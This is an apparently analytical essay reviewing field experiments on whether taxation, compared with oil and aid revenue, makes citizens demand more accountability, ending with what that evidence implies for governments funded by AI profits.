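The people who demanded more of their leaders in Blora and Kampala had just seen someone take part of their money. Most citizens learn about public revenue less directly, from the radio or a newspaper. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), by Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Stephen Knack, tested whether people in Ghana and Uganda watch tax money more closely than other public money when they only hear where the money comes from. The study found that they did not, and it was large enough for that result to be informative.

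### A sentence about the source of the money

In 2014 and 2015, interviewers spoke to 3,566 Ghanaians and 3,186 Ugandans. The samples were nationally representative, except that they included extra people from districts near oil fields. The interviewers told each person that at least 2.1 billion cedis (in Ghana) or 5 trillion shillings (in Uganda) would arrive over the next few years to improve people's lives. They named one of four sources for the money, chosen at random: taxes that everyone would pay on wages and purchases, newly discovered oil, foreign aid to the government, or foreign aid to non-governmental organizations (NGOs).

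People could then sign a petition asking their member of parliament for an agency to track the money, and send a text message to support it. They could also give a watchdog group part of their payment for the interview, which was worth $2.40 in Ghana and 40 cents in Uganda. According to the corrected figures in de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues' *Erratum* (2019), 61 percent of Ghanaians and 58 percent of Ugandans signed, most in their own names. About half in each country gave money. So people cared what happened to the funds, and many who didn't act could have done so if taxes had made them care more.

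*On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues 2018), an earlier draft of the study, combines these actions with a few others, such as willingness to contact a local official. It converts each to standard deviations and averages them into an index. The table shows how much higher the index was for people who heard about taxes, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors. The erratum replaced a faulty data file, and the published estimates hardly changed.

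| Difference in the action index | Uganda | Ghana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes compared with oil | 0.007 (−0.040 to 0.054) | 0.015 (−0.032 to 0.062) |
| Taxes compared with aid | 0.002 (−0.045 to 0.049) | −0.015 (−0.062 to 0.032) |

A null result is convincing only if the study could have detected an effect worth caring about. By the usual rule, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error. The standard error here is 0.024, which gives

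2.8 × 0.024 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations.

If half of people take an action, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so 0.067 standard deviations is about 3.4 points. If hearing about taxes had made people 3.4 points more likely to take each action in the index, the study would probably have detected it. The confidence intervals rule out an average increase of much more than three points, but a smaller effect is still possible.

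For any single action, the study could reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more. Ugandans who heard about taxes were 1.6 points less likely to sign a petition than those who heard about oil, with a confidence interval from about 6 points less likely to 3 points more likely.

Some people also missed the message. When interviewers asked about it many questions later, only about 70 percent could name the source of the money, and people who had heard about taxes failed more often. If taxes affected only those who took in the source, the effect on them would have to be about five points for the study to detect it reliably. The study also found no difference among people who did remember, but those groups are no longer strictly random.

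People also did not expect tax money to do more good or to be safer from theft. Ghanaians who remembered the source of the money were, if anything, more likely to expect politicians to reward their supporters with tax money than with aid. Ross's cost–benefit model suggests that taxes should matter most to people unhappy with public services, but de la Cuesta and colleagues found no sign of this. Opposition supporters and people who distrusted the president also reacted like everyone else.

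### Whether a sentence was enough

A single phrase may be too weak to affect anyone. De la Cuesta and colleagues reply that people did react to the phrase about NGOs. Ugandans thought that aid sent through NGOs was less likely to go astray than money in the government budget, and those who remembered the source took slightly more action to protect it, though in the full sample the difference in action could have been due to chance. This shows that people were listening, but the NGO phrase changed who would spend the money, which matters to people wherever the money comes from.

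A more basic limit is that nearly everyone in the study already paid taxes, at least through prices, and both governments used a mix of taxes, oil and aid. Ugandans who heard about oil money were therefore still taxpayers. The results show that taxpayers do not consider the source of public money when they decide whether to monitor it, but the study could not test how people would behave in a country where hardly anyone paid tax.

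In a parallel experiment, researchers asked roughly 200 current and former members of parliament in Uganda and 300 in Ghana about the same sources of revenue. The members thought taxes would bring no more public benefit than oil or aid, and that members would have no more influence over how the government spent tax money. This is much weaker evidence than the results for citizens. Only about 50 members in Uganda and 75 in Ghana were asked about each source, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The researchers also didn't ask whether voters would punish a member who wasted tax money, which politicians should fear if the theory is right.

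### Six comparisons of aid and oil

Lucy Martin, who designed the Kampala games, ran further experiments with de la Cuesta, Milner and Nielson. *Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two main windfalls, aid and oil. Some scholars think aid does less political harm than oil because donors supervise it. The experiments tested another possible reason, that citizens demand more of their government when the money is aid.

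The evidence came from the two national surveys, three sets of games like Martin's in Accra and Kampala, and a new experiment in Uganda in 2018. None of the six found a difference in the main measure of what people demanded. With each measure rescaled to run from 0 to 100, aid and oil differed by less than one point in the surveys, the games and the new experiment. The designs could detect effects of 0.085 to 0.171 standard deviations, which most researchers would consider small.

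The 2018 experiment is the most useful because it addressed the objection that a phrase is too weak a treatment. Interviewers told 836 people how much aid or oil money Uganda had received over ten years and how much that was per village and household, using a board to help them understand the amounts. To check that people had absorbed this, they asked them to divide ten coins among aid, oil, taxes and debt according to how much each contributed to the budget. People told about aid gave more coins to aid than people told about oil did.

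Their behavior did not change. For example, they were no more likely to write to a national politician or to direct a donation to a good-government group. Neither group differed from a third group that had heard nothing about revenue. If windfalls made people passive because they think of the money as free, news of a large one should have reduced their demands. But these people were still paying taxes, so the experiment tests only the effect of knowing about a windfall, not the other effects of living under a government that no longer taxes its citizens.

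### Whether people think all public money is theirs

The 2019 study offers two explanations for its null result. One is that people may feel that oil and aid money belongs to them as much as tax money does. Paler's results from Blora fit this explanation, since most people there thought the district budget belonged to citizens even after hearing that it came mainly from windfalls.

De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Owning It*, tested whether such a feeling makes people demand more. They used Martin's game of Leaders and Citizens. Three experiments in Kampala in 2017 involved 1,032 Citizens, who each played five rounds:

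- In the tax experiment, some Citizens paid half of their ten coins in tax, as in Martin's version. Others paid nothing, and the fund came from oil, aid or an unspecified grant.
- In the oil experiment, nobody paid tax. The experimenter told some Citizens that five of the ten coins in the fund represented "the share of the oil money that belongs to you." Others heard only that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans, or that the fund came from oil.
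- The aid experiment was similar, with a personal share of the aid money for some Citizens and no mention of ownership for the rest.

The outcome was again the smallest payment a Citizen would accept, which averaged between 4.3 and 5.4 coins in the different versions.

| What raised the Citizen's claim | Increase in the smallest acceptable payment, in coins | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
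| Paying a tax of five coins | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.64 |
| Hearing that five coins of oil money were theirs | 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.78 |
| Hearing that five coins of aid money were theirs | 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.68 |

A few words about ownership therefore had about as much effect as taking half of someone's wage, though the margins of error are too wide to show that the effects are equal. This is relevant to Paler and Martin's disagreement over why taxation matters. A Citizen who never held the oil coins had not lost them as a taxpayer loses wages, so loss aversion from paying tax can't be the whole explanation. De la Cuesta and colleagues argue that a sense of ownership comes first, because people feel a loss only if they thought the thing was theirs.

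Telling Citizens that oil was meant to belong to all Ugandans had no detectable effect, while telling them about a personal share of five coins did. De la Cuesta and colleagues take this as evidence that people must feel the money is theirs, and that reminding them how it should be spent is not enough. But the personal version also gave Citizens a number. They may have concluded that five coins was the proper payment, as taxpayers who had handed over five coins might. The version about all Ugandans named no amount, so comparing the two versions cannot rule this out.

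Citizens also rated how strongly they felt the fund belonged to them. Those who felt this more strongly demanded more, and the researchers estimate that the feeling accounts for about half of the tax's effect. But Citizens gave this rating after the last round, and people who had just chosen to punish Leaders might say the fund was theirs to justify that choice.

These games support the idea that ownership increases demands, but they only partly fit the explanation of the 2019 result. Paying a tax strengthened people's sense of ownership in Kampala, and a similar game in Ghana in 2016 gave the same result. That would not have happened if people already felt that all public money was equally theirs. Paying a tax may create a sense of ownership that a mention of taxes in an interview does not.

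Rulers may try to weaken citizens' sense of ownership. De la Cuesta and colleagues point out that Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's reserves "my oil". They suggest that such claims may lower what citizens expect to receive.

Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, also tried to increase people's sense of ownership outside the laboratory, in a survey of 2,514 Ugandans. Interviewers told some of them how much oil or aid money the government had received and which local services and household purchases it could have paid for. This strengthened their sense of ownership but did not significantly change behavior in the full sample, only among people who felt they had little political influence. That is weaker evidence than an effect across the whole sample, and it is hard to see why the people least confident of being heard should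 be the ones to act.

### Whether people notice the taxes they pay

The other explanation is that many people don't notice the taxes they pay. In one Ugandan survey, only 7.5 percent of people said they paid income tax. Most of the rest pay value-added tax, but if they don't notice it, they may see no more reason to guard tax money than oil money.

The 2019 experiment gives this explanation little support. Interviewers told people that the taxes were ones on wages and purchases "that will be paid by all" Ghanaians or Ugandans, so the taxes were not hidden, at least at that moment. De la Cuesta and colleagues also looked separately at urban Ghanaians who reported paying income or sales tax. If the problem were that most people don't know they pay, this group should have reacted to the mention of taxes, but they reacted like everyone else. The researchers didn't know which Ugandans reported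 paying these taxes, so they used wealth instead.

A weaker version of the explanation is still possible. Someone who has paid value-added tax for twenty years without thinking about it may understand the interviewer and still feel nothing about the money. Evidence from outside the experiments gives this version little support. The African regressions found no reliable difference between direct and indirect taxes, and Ghanaians marched against value-added tax in 1995.

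### Taxes and mining money in Peru

The experiments in Ghana and Uganda varied either the source of the money or people's sense of ownership. Alvarado and colleagues varied both in one experiment in rural Peruvian districts that receive a share of mining fees. They told people about their municipality's budget and described the money as coming from either local taxes or mining. Some people also received a message meant to strengthen their sense that the money belonged to them. The size of the budget stayed the same throughout, which matters because people may demand more of a government they think is rich, whatever the source of its money.

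People felt more ownership of the budget when they thought it came from taxes, after the researchers controlled for how large people expected it to be. In a separate national survey, which did not assign the source at random, Peruvians did not seem to feel more ownership of taxes than of resource money. Alvarado and colleagues think such surveys cannot settle the question because they cannot separate the effect of the money's source from other influences. The difference may also be small enough to disappear in everyday life.

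The message about ownership worked less well than the one in the Kampala games. It slightly increased people's sense of ownership of tax money but not of mining money. A campaign to make citizens guard a windfall would need the opposite result. The message may have worked less well because people in these districts already had settled views about mining money, whereas players in Kampala had never thought about the coins in the fund before.

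The message also affected only people who reported paying at least two kinds of tax. That supports the visibility explanation, since the message should have little effect on people who don't think of themselves as taxpayers. But the researchers could not randomly assign how many taxes people reported paying, and those who can name several are probably also better informed or better off.

A stronger sense of ownership over tax money made people more likely to say they would monitor the municipality. It had no effect on more demanding actions, such as taking part in local politics or punishing officials.

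The most surprising finding is that, among people who sent their mayor a personal message, those who thought the budget came from taxes were more likely to ask for benefits for themselves or a narrow group than those who thought it came from mining. Fiscal contract theory usually assumes that taxpayers want better public services, but they may also feel entitled to favors. The evidence is limited because beliefs about the source of the money could also have affected who chose to write. If the finding is right, stronger demands from taxpayers could encourage a mayor to hand out favors instead of building schools.

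### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in how they made the money a tax and in what they then asked people to do.

| Experiment | What made the money a tax | What people could do | Effect of the tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blora, 2010 | A canvasser took 4,000 of 14,000 rupiah | Learn about the budget, return a postcard | More interest in the budget, no more postcards |
| Games in Kampala, 2012 and 2017 | An experimenter took five of ten coins | Pay to punish a Leader | Higher demands |
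| Surveys in Ghana and Uganda, 2014–2015 | An interviewer mentioned taxes | Sign a petition, send a text, donate | None detected |
| Peruvian mining districts | An interviewer said the budget came from local taxes | Monitor the municipality, write to the mayor | More ownership, more requests for particular benefits |

Differences between the countries can't explain the pattern, because Ghana and Uganda each produced both kinds of result, with mostly the same researchers. The games used volunteers from the capitals while the surveys covered whole countries, but taxpayers living in towns in the Ghanaian survey showed no effect either. The surveys probably didn't lack statistical power. The tax in the 2017 games moved Citizens by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The survey index had a standard deviation of about half a unit, judging from its standard errors and the size of the groups, so the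 surveys could detect an effect less than half as large.

Whether an experiment actually takes money from people explains part of the disagreement. Alvarado and colleagues describe an online experiment by Hoem Sjursen in which taxation made people more willing to punish a leader only if they had both earned the money and held it before the tax. Reading a sentence about future taxes meets neither condition. *Owning It* suggests that payment is not strictly necessary, but that a personal claim may be. The survey's phrase about taxes that everyone would pay resembles the statement that oil belongs to all Ugandans, which also had no effect. In both cases, people heard about a collective fund and could not identify any part of it as their own.

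Yet a label alone did matter in Martin's survey of nine Ugandan districts, where people more often chose to punish an official who stole taxes than one who stole aid. They had to choose between the two officials, while each person in the 2019 study heard about only one source of money and couldn't compare. The second setup is closer to ordinary politics, since news of stolen taxes rarely comes with matching news of stolen aid.

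The outcome a study measures probably matters at least as much as whether the money came from a tax. In the games, punishment always worked, whereas one more signature on the petition was unlikely to decide whether the agency would exist. The petition also asked people to support the agency before anyone had misused the money. But even in Blora, where canvassers did take money, the tax did not lead more people to return the postcard. In Uganda and Peru, attempts to strengthen people's sense of ownership had some success, but most people's political behavior stayed the same.

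The positive and null results therefore conflict less than they seem to. People get angrier at a leader who keeps too much money when they have lost some of their own or been told that a definite share is theirs. So far, that anger has appeared mainly in attitudes and in games where punishing the leader costs little and is certain to take effect. The demand step requires people to act on their anger through petitions, protests and votes, and the experiments have found little difference between taxes and windfalls in those actions.

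## A randomized tax campaign in Congo and later field experiments

In 2016, a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo taxed people for the first time in Kananga, a city of about a million. The Ghanaian and Ugandan surveys could not show the effects of a first tax, but Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) found that Kananga residents made more demands of the government after tax collectors came to their doors, although few of them paid.

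In 2015 Congo split its provinces into smaller ones, and the province governed from Kananga lost a territory rich in diamonds. The province's finance minister said revenue fell by 40 percent. Needing money, the governor turned to a property tax that the province had never tried to collect from ordinary residents.

### Collectors at the door

From April to December 2016, collectors went door to door in randomly chosen neighborhoods. They recorded each owner's name, wrote a taxpayer number on the wall or door, and asked for payment on the spot. About nine in ten owners owed $2 a year, roughly a day's income for the median household. In the other neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but almost nobody did. Before the campaign, one in five properties across the city received a flier about it, so news of the tax alone is unlikely to explain later differences between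 the two groups.

The results cover 356 neighborhoods. In those that collectors visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere.

In early 2017, survey staff visited 2,913 property owners in both groups of neighborhoods and offered them two ways to address the provincial government. They invited most owners to a town hall meeting on taxes and public spending, chaired by the finance minister and the head of the tax ministry. They also gave everyone a form for evaluating the government, which owners could leave anonymously in a locked box downtown. The form's questions did not mention taxes. The confidence intervals in the table come from Weigel's standard errors.

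| What people did | Untaxed neighborhoods | Increase in taxed neighborhoods, in percentage points | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attended a meeting (if invited) | 17% | 4.5 | 0.6 to 8.4 |
| Submitted an evaluation | 9.9% | 2.4 | 0.0 to 4.8 |
| Did at least one of these | 16% | 5.0 | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| Did both | 3.5% | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |

The share of people who did at least one of these things rose by five percentage points, or 31 percent. In over 90 percent of the evaluations, people asked the government to do better.

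Taking part was expensive. Some people lived 13 kilometers from the meeting place, and most residents travel across the city by motorcycle taxi. Weigel estimates that transport cost the average participant 73 percent of a day's household income, and that the total was 103 percent including the value of their time. In Blora, by contrast, the simulated tax did not lead more people even to return a postcard. Weigel measured participation in Kananga an average of eight months after the collectors' work, a longer period than the laboratory games could cover, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

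### Why people who had not paid took part

In the taxed neighborhoods, 20.8 percent of people took part in at least one way, and 86 percent of those participants had not paid the tax. People who had both paid and taken part were therefore only about

0.14 × 20.8 ≈ 2.9 percent

of everyone surveyed there. Even if none of them would have taken part without the campaign, they could account for at most 2.9 of the five points. The other two points or more must have come from people who had paid nothing. Their true share is probably larger, because registered owners who paid were no more likely to take part than registered owners who did not. Loss aversion and a sense of ownership can explain this only if the prospect of paying is enough to produce them.

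Registration predicted participation better than payment did. Within the taxed neighborhoods, owners whom the collectors had registered were about four percentage points more likely to take part than owners they had missed. Weigel thinks collectors mostly missed houses by accident, since they earned money for each one they listed. But people who are hard to find at home may also be less likely to attend a meeting.

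One explanation is that the collectors changed what people believed about the state. Before the campaign, only about 40 percent of residents had heard of the provincial tax ministry. A collector with a tablet and a receipt printer was evidence that the government could find people and raise money. If residents expect the government to have more money and more power over their lives, they have a stronger reason to try to influence it.

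The campaign seems to have persuaded people that the government could collect money, but not that it could do much with it. Compared with people in untaxed neighborhoods, those in taxed ones thought that more of their fellow citizens paid the tax, by 0.34 standard deviations. They also expected more of the money to reach the treasury (0.19) and less of it to be wasted or stolen afterwards (0.11), and they held the provincial government more responsible for public services (0.12). However, they did not think it was any better at building roads or supplying electricity, and they didn't rate its overall performance more highly.

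The bargaining explanation is that asking people for money gives them something to withhold. At the meetings, about a third of citizens' comments explicitly linked paying taxes to getting better government. One resident asked why anyone should pay while erosion threatened their neighborhoods and the government did nothing. The change in beliefs about responsibility also fits this explanation. Weigel thinks bargaining best explains the evidence, but that the signal of a capable state also played some role.

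The two explanations make different predictions about who should take part:

| Comparison | If collectors signaled a capable state | If people were bargaining | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered owners who paid and those who did not | No difference | Those who did not pay take part more | No clear difference |
| Untaxed people living near taxed neighborhoods and those farther away | Those nearby take part more | No difference | No difference |
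| Owners visited several times and those visited once | Those visited more often take part more | No difference | No clear difference |
| Neighborhoods with little earlier contact with the state and those with more | Larger effect where there was little contact | No difference | Larger effect where there was little contact |

These results are evenly split between the two accounts. The 86 percent figure doesn't help decide between them, because about 88 percent of all owners in the taxed neighborhoods had not paid, so participants were much like everyone else. The comments are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the meetings were about taxes and spending, and the note-takers could only guess which speakers came from taxed neighborhoods.

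The first comparison, however, is weaker evidence against the bargaining account than Weigel suggests. Weigel reasons that people who have paid can no longer threaten to refuse. But the tax is due every year, so someone who paid in 2016 could still threaten not to pay in 2017.

A further experiment could separate the two. Officials with the same tablets might register households for a free health card instead of a tax. If participation rose as much as it did in Kananga, the signal would be enough to explain the increase. Researchers could also compare a tax that people can refuse to pay with one that employers deduct from wages, which workers cannot withhold. The answer matters because a government could signal competence without taxing anyone, for example by delivering benefits door to door.

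### Bribes, the militia conflict and the invitations

Kananga's collectors took few bribes, and the campaign did not increase bribery. The low figure does not seem to reflect reluctance to admit bribery, since nearly half of motorcycle taxi drivers in a study of the city's tolls admitted paying bribes. Weigel argues that collectors took few bribes because they did not know how closely the government would check their work, and because most of them dealt with each owner only once. Bribery could grow if collectors returned every year.

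An earlier experiment in Pakistan's Punjab province paid property tax collectors according to the revenue they brought in. Harvard Magazine's *Tax Collection and Civil Society* (2016) reports that most of the extra revenue came from a small group of well-off owners, while others paid higher bribes to avoid the full tax. Surveys found no significant change in attitudes toward the government. Owners who can bribe a collector have less need to bargain with the government, so the rise in participation in Kananga may have depended on honest collection.

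Militia violence disrupted the study in early 2017. Survey staff could not work in one district, Nganza, so Weigel dropped its 71 neighborhoods. Because these were spread about evenly between the taxed and untaxed groups, the loss should not bias the comparison, but people in Nganza might have reacted differently to the tax campaign. The government also canceled all meetings after April 1, so a third of the people surveyed could not attend one.

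The larger limit is that the government worked with Weigel to open both channels of participation. The experiment therefore shows that taxed people are more likely to use an opportunity officials give them, whereas in the usual historical story taxpayers had to force rulers to give them one. The channels did resemble things people in Kananga already did, such as writing formal letters of complaint, and Weigel could not use voting as a measure because the national authorities had canceled elections in 2016 and 2017.

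People also directed their new demands narrowly at the provincial government, which was collecting the tax. Those in taxed neighborhoods did not report more interest in politics or more involvement at the national level. They reported less contact with their city chiefs, the local notables who organize repairs and settle disputes, so some of the rise in participation may have been a shift from the chiefs to the province.

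### When a local chief collects the tax

The province resumed door-to-door collection in 2018 and randomly assigned some neighborhoods to state agents and others to city chiefs. Chiefs often hold their position for life, and residents trust them far more than state collectors. If people direct their demands at whoever collects the tax, a government could avoid those demands by having chiefs collect it.

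*Delegating Tax Collection Does Not Adversely Affect Demand for Accountability* (Ahrenshop, Bergeron and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,631 citizens in 101 neighborhoods. About a year after the tax campaign, the government and the chiefs jointly ran a program of cash payments to poor households. Citizens could ask a respected civic group to hold a public audit of the government's part in the program, the chief's part, or both. They had to take each request to a box in the city center, and transport there cost about a day's wage.

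About 17 percent asked for an audit of the state, and a similar share asked for an audit of the chief. Requests to audit the state were 1.4 percentage points lower where chiefs had collected the tax, with a confidence interval from about 7 points lower to 4 points higher. The study found no evidence that chiefs shield the state from demands, but it cannot rule out a fall as large as the rise that Weigel found after the 2016 campaign. Only five neighborhoods in this part of the study had no tax campaign, so it also provides little evidence on whether taxation itself increased requests.

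The result gives slightly more support to bargaining than to the other explanation for the 2016 campaign, that tax collection showed residents the state was capable. A stranger from the tax ministry should be a stronger sign of a capable state than a familiar chief, but residents thought the state equally capable under both. Bargaining would lead residents to make similar demands on the state under either collector, since the province received the money both times and residents generally knew it. However, residents had already seen the 2016 campaign and may have formed their opinion of the state then.

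Ahrenshop and colleagues also addressed some people as "taxpayers" and others as "citizens" on the audit form, but the wording made no difference. So far, the tax campaign in Kananga has changed political behavior that takes effort, but merely mentioning taxes has not, either there or in the Ghanaian and Ugandan surveys.

### Does a say make people pay?

In the small model of the ruler's choice, a ruler concedes only if people pay more once they have a say. Grieco, Kamara and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with a real tax in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, in *Participation, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity in Weak States*. Working with the city council, they randomly chose half of 3,618 property owners to join neighborhood WhatsApp groups. Members discussed what their area needed, put their views to local politicians and voted on services worth about $1,500, which the city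 delivered six months later. Owners outside the groups got the same services, so the two halves differed only in whether they had a say.

The groups improved members' opinions of the government on all nine of the researchers' measures, including how much influence people thought they had. But on average, members were no more likely to pay their property tax. Supporters of the mayor's party became 7.4 percentage points more likely to pay, and everyone else became 4.0 points less likely. Grieco and colleagues think that the discussions taught members where each party stood on the city's contested tax reform, and that members then followed their own party's position.

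If that is right, a mayor who wants more revenue does best by consulting only supporters, which is unlikely to lead to general representation. But a vote on one small project is a much weaker concession than a seat in an assembly. The Freetown result should lower confidence that small concessions pay for themselves, but it does not test larger ones.

*Rebuilding the social compact* (Khan, Khwaja and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in 500 neighborhoods of Lahore and Faisalabad, in Punjab. In some neighborhoods, the government asked taxpayers which services they wanted. In others, it promised to spend 35 percent of the neighborhood's property tax locally, and in a third group it did both. The government delivered the services, but many residents did not know they were in a special program or had received anything extra. The early effects on tax payments and attitudes toward the state were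 muted.

Mahvish Shaukat, one of the researchers, has posted later results on her website from a version of the trial in which some residents were also told what services they had received. She reports positive but modest effects on payments and attitudes, which were largest where the government both delivered services and told people about them. A government that provides services in return for taxes may therefore get little credit unless it also tells residents about them.

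*The Fiscal Contract up Close* (2024) used a large public works experiment in Mexico City that improved infrastructure and raised property values. Owners did not become more likely to pay their property tax, even when reminded of the link between taxes and services, and the estimates rule out small increases. One likely reason is that owners get the new street whether or not they pay for it. Unless taxpayers act together, a ruler who gives them something can't be sure of getting more revenue in return.

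### What the government did in reply

These trials in Freetown, Punjab and Mexico City started with a concession and measured how taxpayers reacted. The theory needs evidence of the opposite sequence, in which a government taxes people, they make demands, and the government concedes. Weigel's experiment covers only the first two steps. Comparing taxed and untaxed neighborhoods under one provincial government could not show how that government responded, because roads and power lines serve areas much larger than a neighborhood and budgets take years to change.

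There is reason to doubt that the response in Kananga was large. The campaign increased property tax collection about a hundredfold without any promise of representation, but the tax still supplied less than 5 percent of provincial revenue. If concessions had tripled the amount collected, total revenue would have risen by only about 10 percent. Weigel also points out that everyone the collectors visit may become more demanding, although only about one in nine pays. A government that dislikes those demands could switch to taxes hidden in prices.

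To measure concessions, researchers need to compare many governments that each control their own budget. A local property tax reform that began in Sierra Leone in 2013 came closer to allowing this comparison. Prichard, Jibao and Orgeira Pillai (2024), in *Sub-national property tax reform and tax bargaining*, used surveys of the same people in 2012 and 2017, in districts with and without the reform. People in the reformed districts reported large improvements in public services. They also learned more about politics, became more active in some ways, and were more inclined to make paying tax conditional on what the government did.

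This is the best evidence from these field studies that governments respond to the people they tax, but it has two weaknesses. Assignment to the reform was only approximately random, so the reformed districts may have differed in other ways. The study also measured services by what people said about them. In Punjab, residents failed to notice services they had received, while in Kananga people's trust in how the government handled money rose with no sign that services had improved. Spending records, or counts of working clinics and repaired roads, would be more convincing.

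None of these experiments followed a concession long enough to see whether it became an institution. Events in Punjab show why that matters. The researchers had enlisted elected local councillors to rally taxpayers and remind them what their taxes paid for. In May 2019 the provincial government decided to dissolve the councils, about two years before the councillors' terms were due to end.

Some researchers have begun to study the politicians and tax officials who receive taxpayers' demands. *The Political Economy of Progressive Property Tax Reform* (Best, Abbas and colleagues) describes two experiments in Punjab, the second of which measures how they respond to demands from different groups of citizens. The second experiment's registry entry, *The Political Economy of Progressive Tax Reform. Part 2* (Abbas 2025), lists it as completed in June 2025. It lasted two months, which is long enough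 to learn whom officials want to please but too short to see whether they change a budget.

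## What the evidence implies for governments funded by AI

The governments in Kananga and Freetown were trying to raise more money from their citizens, whereas writers on AI worry about governments that no longer need that money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays by Drago and Laine (2025), argues that states and companies with AI income "won't need to rely on people for revenue" and will stop investing in them.

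Drago and Laine take most of their evidence from oil and mining states. Their chapter on this cites none of the regressions or experiments that test how taxation affects representation. The closest is Miguel Centeno's 1997 work on nineteenth-century Latin America, where governments had other sources of money, so wars did not lead them to build strong tax systems. That supports the claim that governments make little effort to tax when they can easily get money elsewhere, but it doesn't show that untaxed citizens lose influence over their government.

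*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, repeats the argument and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Figures in *The Intelligence Curse* contradict this for Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but infant mortality there was still 109 in 2010. Both countries had autocrats with little need for taxpayers, so the lack of taxation can't explain why only Omanis got clinics. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

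### Taxes, work and soldiers

Drago and Laine's argument about money combines a claim about leverage with one about investment. The leverage claim, the subject of most research on taxation, is that citizens who pay taxes can demand something in return. The investment claim is that a government gets back some of the money it spends educating a child if it taxes wages, but not if its revenue comes from AI.

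The investment claim does not depend on taxpayers making demands. Evidence from Russia gives it some support, since cities that could keep more of their tax revenue provided better services. But in the 1980s, Brazilian towns that raised almost no taxes of their own spent federal transfers on education, and Indonesian districts built schools with a permanent grant. The prediction that an AI-funded government would neglect its schools is therefore less well supported than the prediction that it would listen less to its citizens.

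*Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary people have had power over governments since industrialization partly because they could strike and because governments needed them to fill mass armies. Strikes would do a country little harm if AI did the work, and a ruler would need fewer people to obey orders if autonomous weapons did the fighting. AI also makes it cheap to watch people who object. The essay cites a Carnegie Endowment count, which found that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI surveillance in 2019.

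*The Intelligence Curse* illustrates the military argument with bronze and iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely.

Studies of taxation can't test the arguments about work and soldiers, because every government in them needed its people's labor and human soldiers or police. Even if taxation had no effect on representation, those arguments could still be right. Oil states are a poor guide too, because their rulers still have to pay soldiers, who can refuse to shoot.

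### What critics dispute

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of Kulveit and colleagues, disputes the economic part of their case. The critic argues that even if nobody earns a wage, people will own the capital that AI runs on, and that if AI systems earn income themselves, governments can tax it at more than 50 percent and distribute the revenue. But the critic mostly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues on the question that tax research can inform, accepting that states lose a reason to put citizens first once citizens' labor has no value. The critic expects power to end up with a small group of capital owners, executives and officials, and doubts only that this group would also lose control.

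The proposed remedy also gives the state a larger role. A person who loses their savings today can still work, but someone who lives on the proceeds of an AI tax has to trust the government to keep collecting the tax and distributing the money.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) offer a more direct challenge, arguing that writers on gradual disempowerment underestimate the institutions that have steered liberal societies past previously predicted crises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes the mechanisms in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. Drago and Laine concede that institutions have a lot of inertia but think incentives outweigh it in the long run, so institutional solutions alone would not be stable.

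The cross-national evidence gives Goldstein and Salib some support, because windfalls have done much more to preserve autocracies than to destroy democracies. But the democracies in those data still needed taxpayers and workers, so the evidence doesn't show whether their institutions would survive if governments needed neither.

### Where the money comes from now

In the 2025 fiscal year, the US federal government got about half its revenue from the individual income tax and another third from payroll taxes on wages. The corporate income tax brought in a little under a tenth. Some individual income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, so taxes on work make up less than five-sixths of revenue, but they are still by far the largest source.

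Other rich countries also depend on work. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe labor income as the main source of revenue in advanced economies, with consumption taxes in a supporting role. They warn that AI could erode both. Irwin and colleagues reproduce their formula for the most that a government can raise from labor, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

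Here α is the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets 40 percent of income, labor taxes can raise at most 0.6/1.3, or 46 percent of GDP. With the same ε, the limit drops to 18 percent if capital gets 80 percent of income, and to about 5 percent if it gets 95 percent. Governments in rich countries typically spend around 40 percent of GDP, so they would have to raise most of their revenue from other sources well before work disappears.

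Drago and Laine suggest watching government budgets for this shift. By their figures, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They say the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets look more like these two. But Norway is one of the most democratic countries in the world, so a budget like this wouldn't alone show that a government had stopped answering to its people.

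### Taxes on AI firms' profits

The simplest replacement for taxes on wages is a tax on the firms that profit from AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that governments should rely more on capital taxes relative to labor taxes as capital's share of income rises, even if automation is limited.

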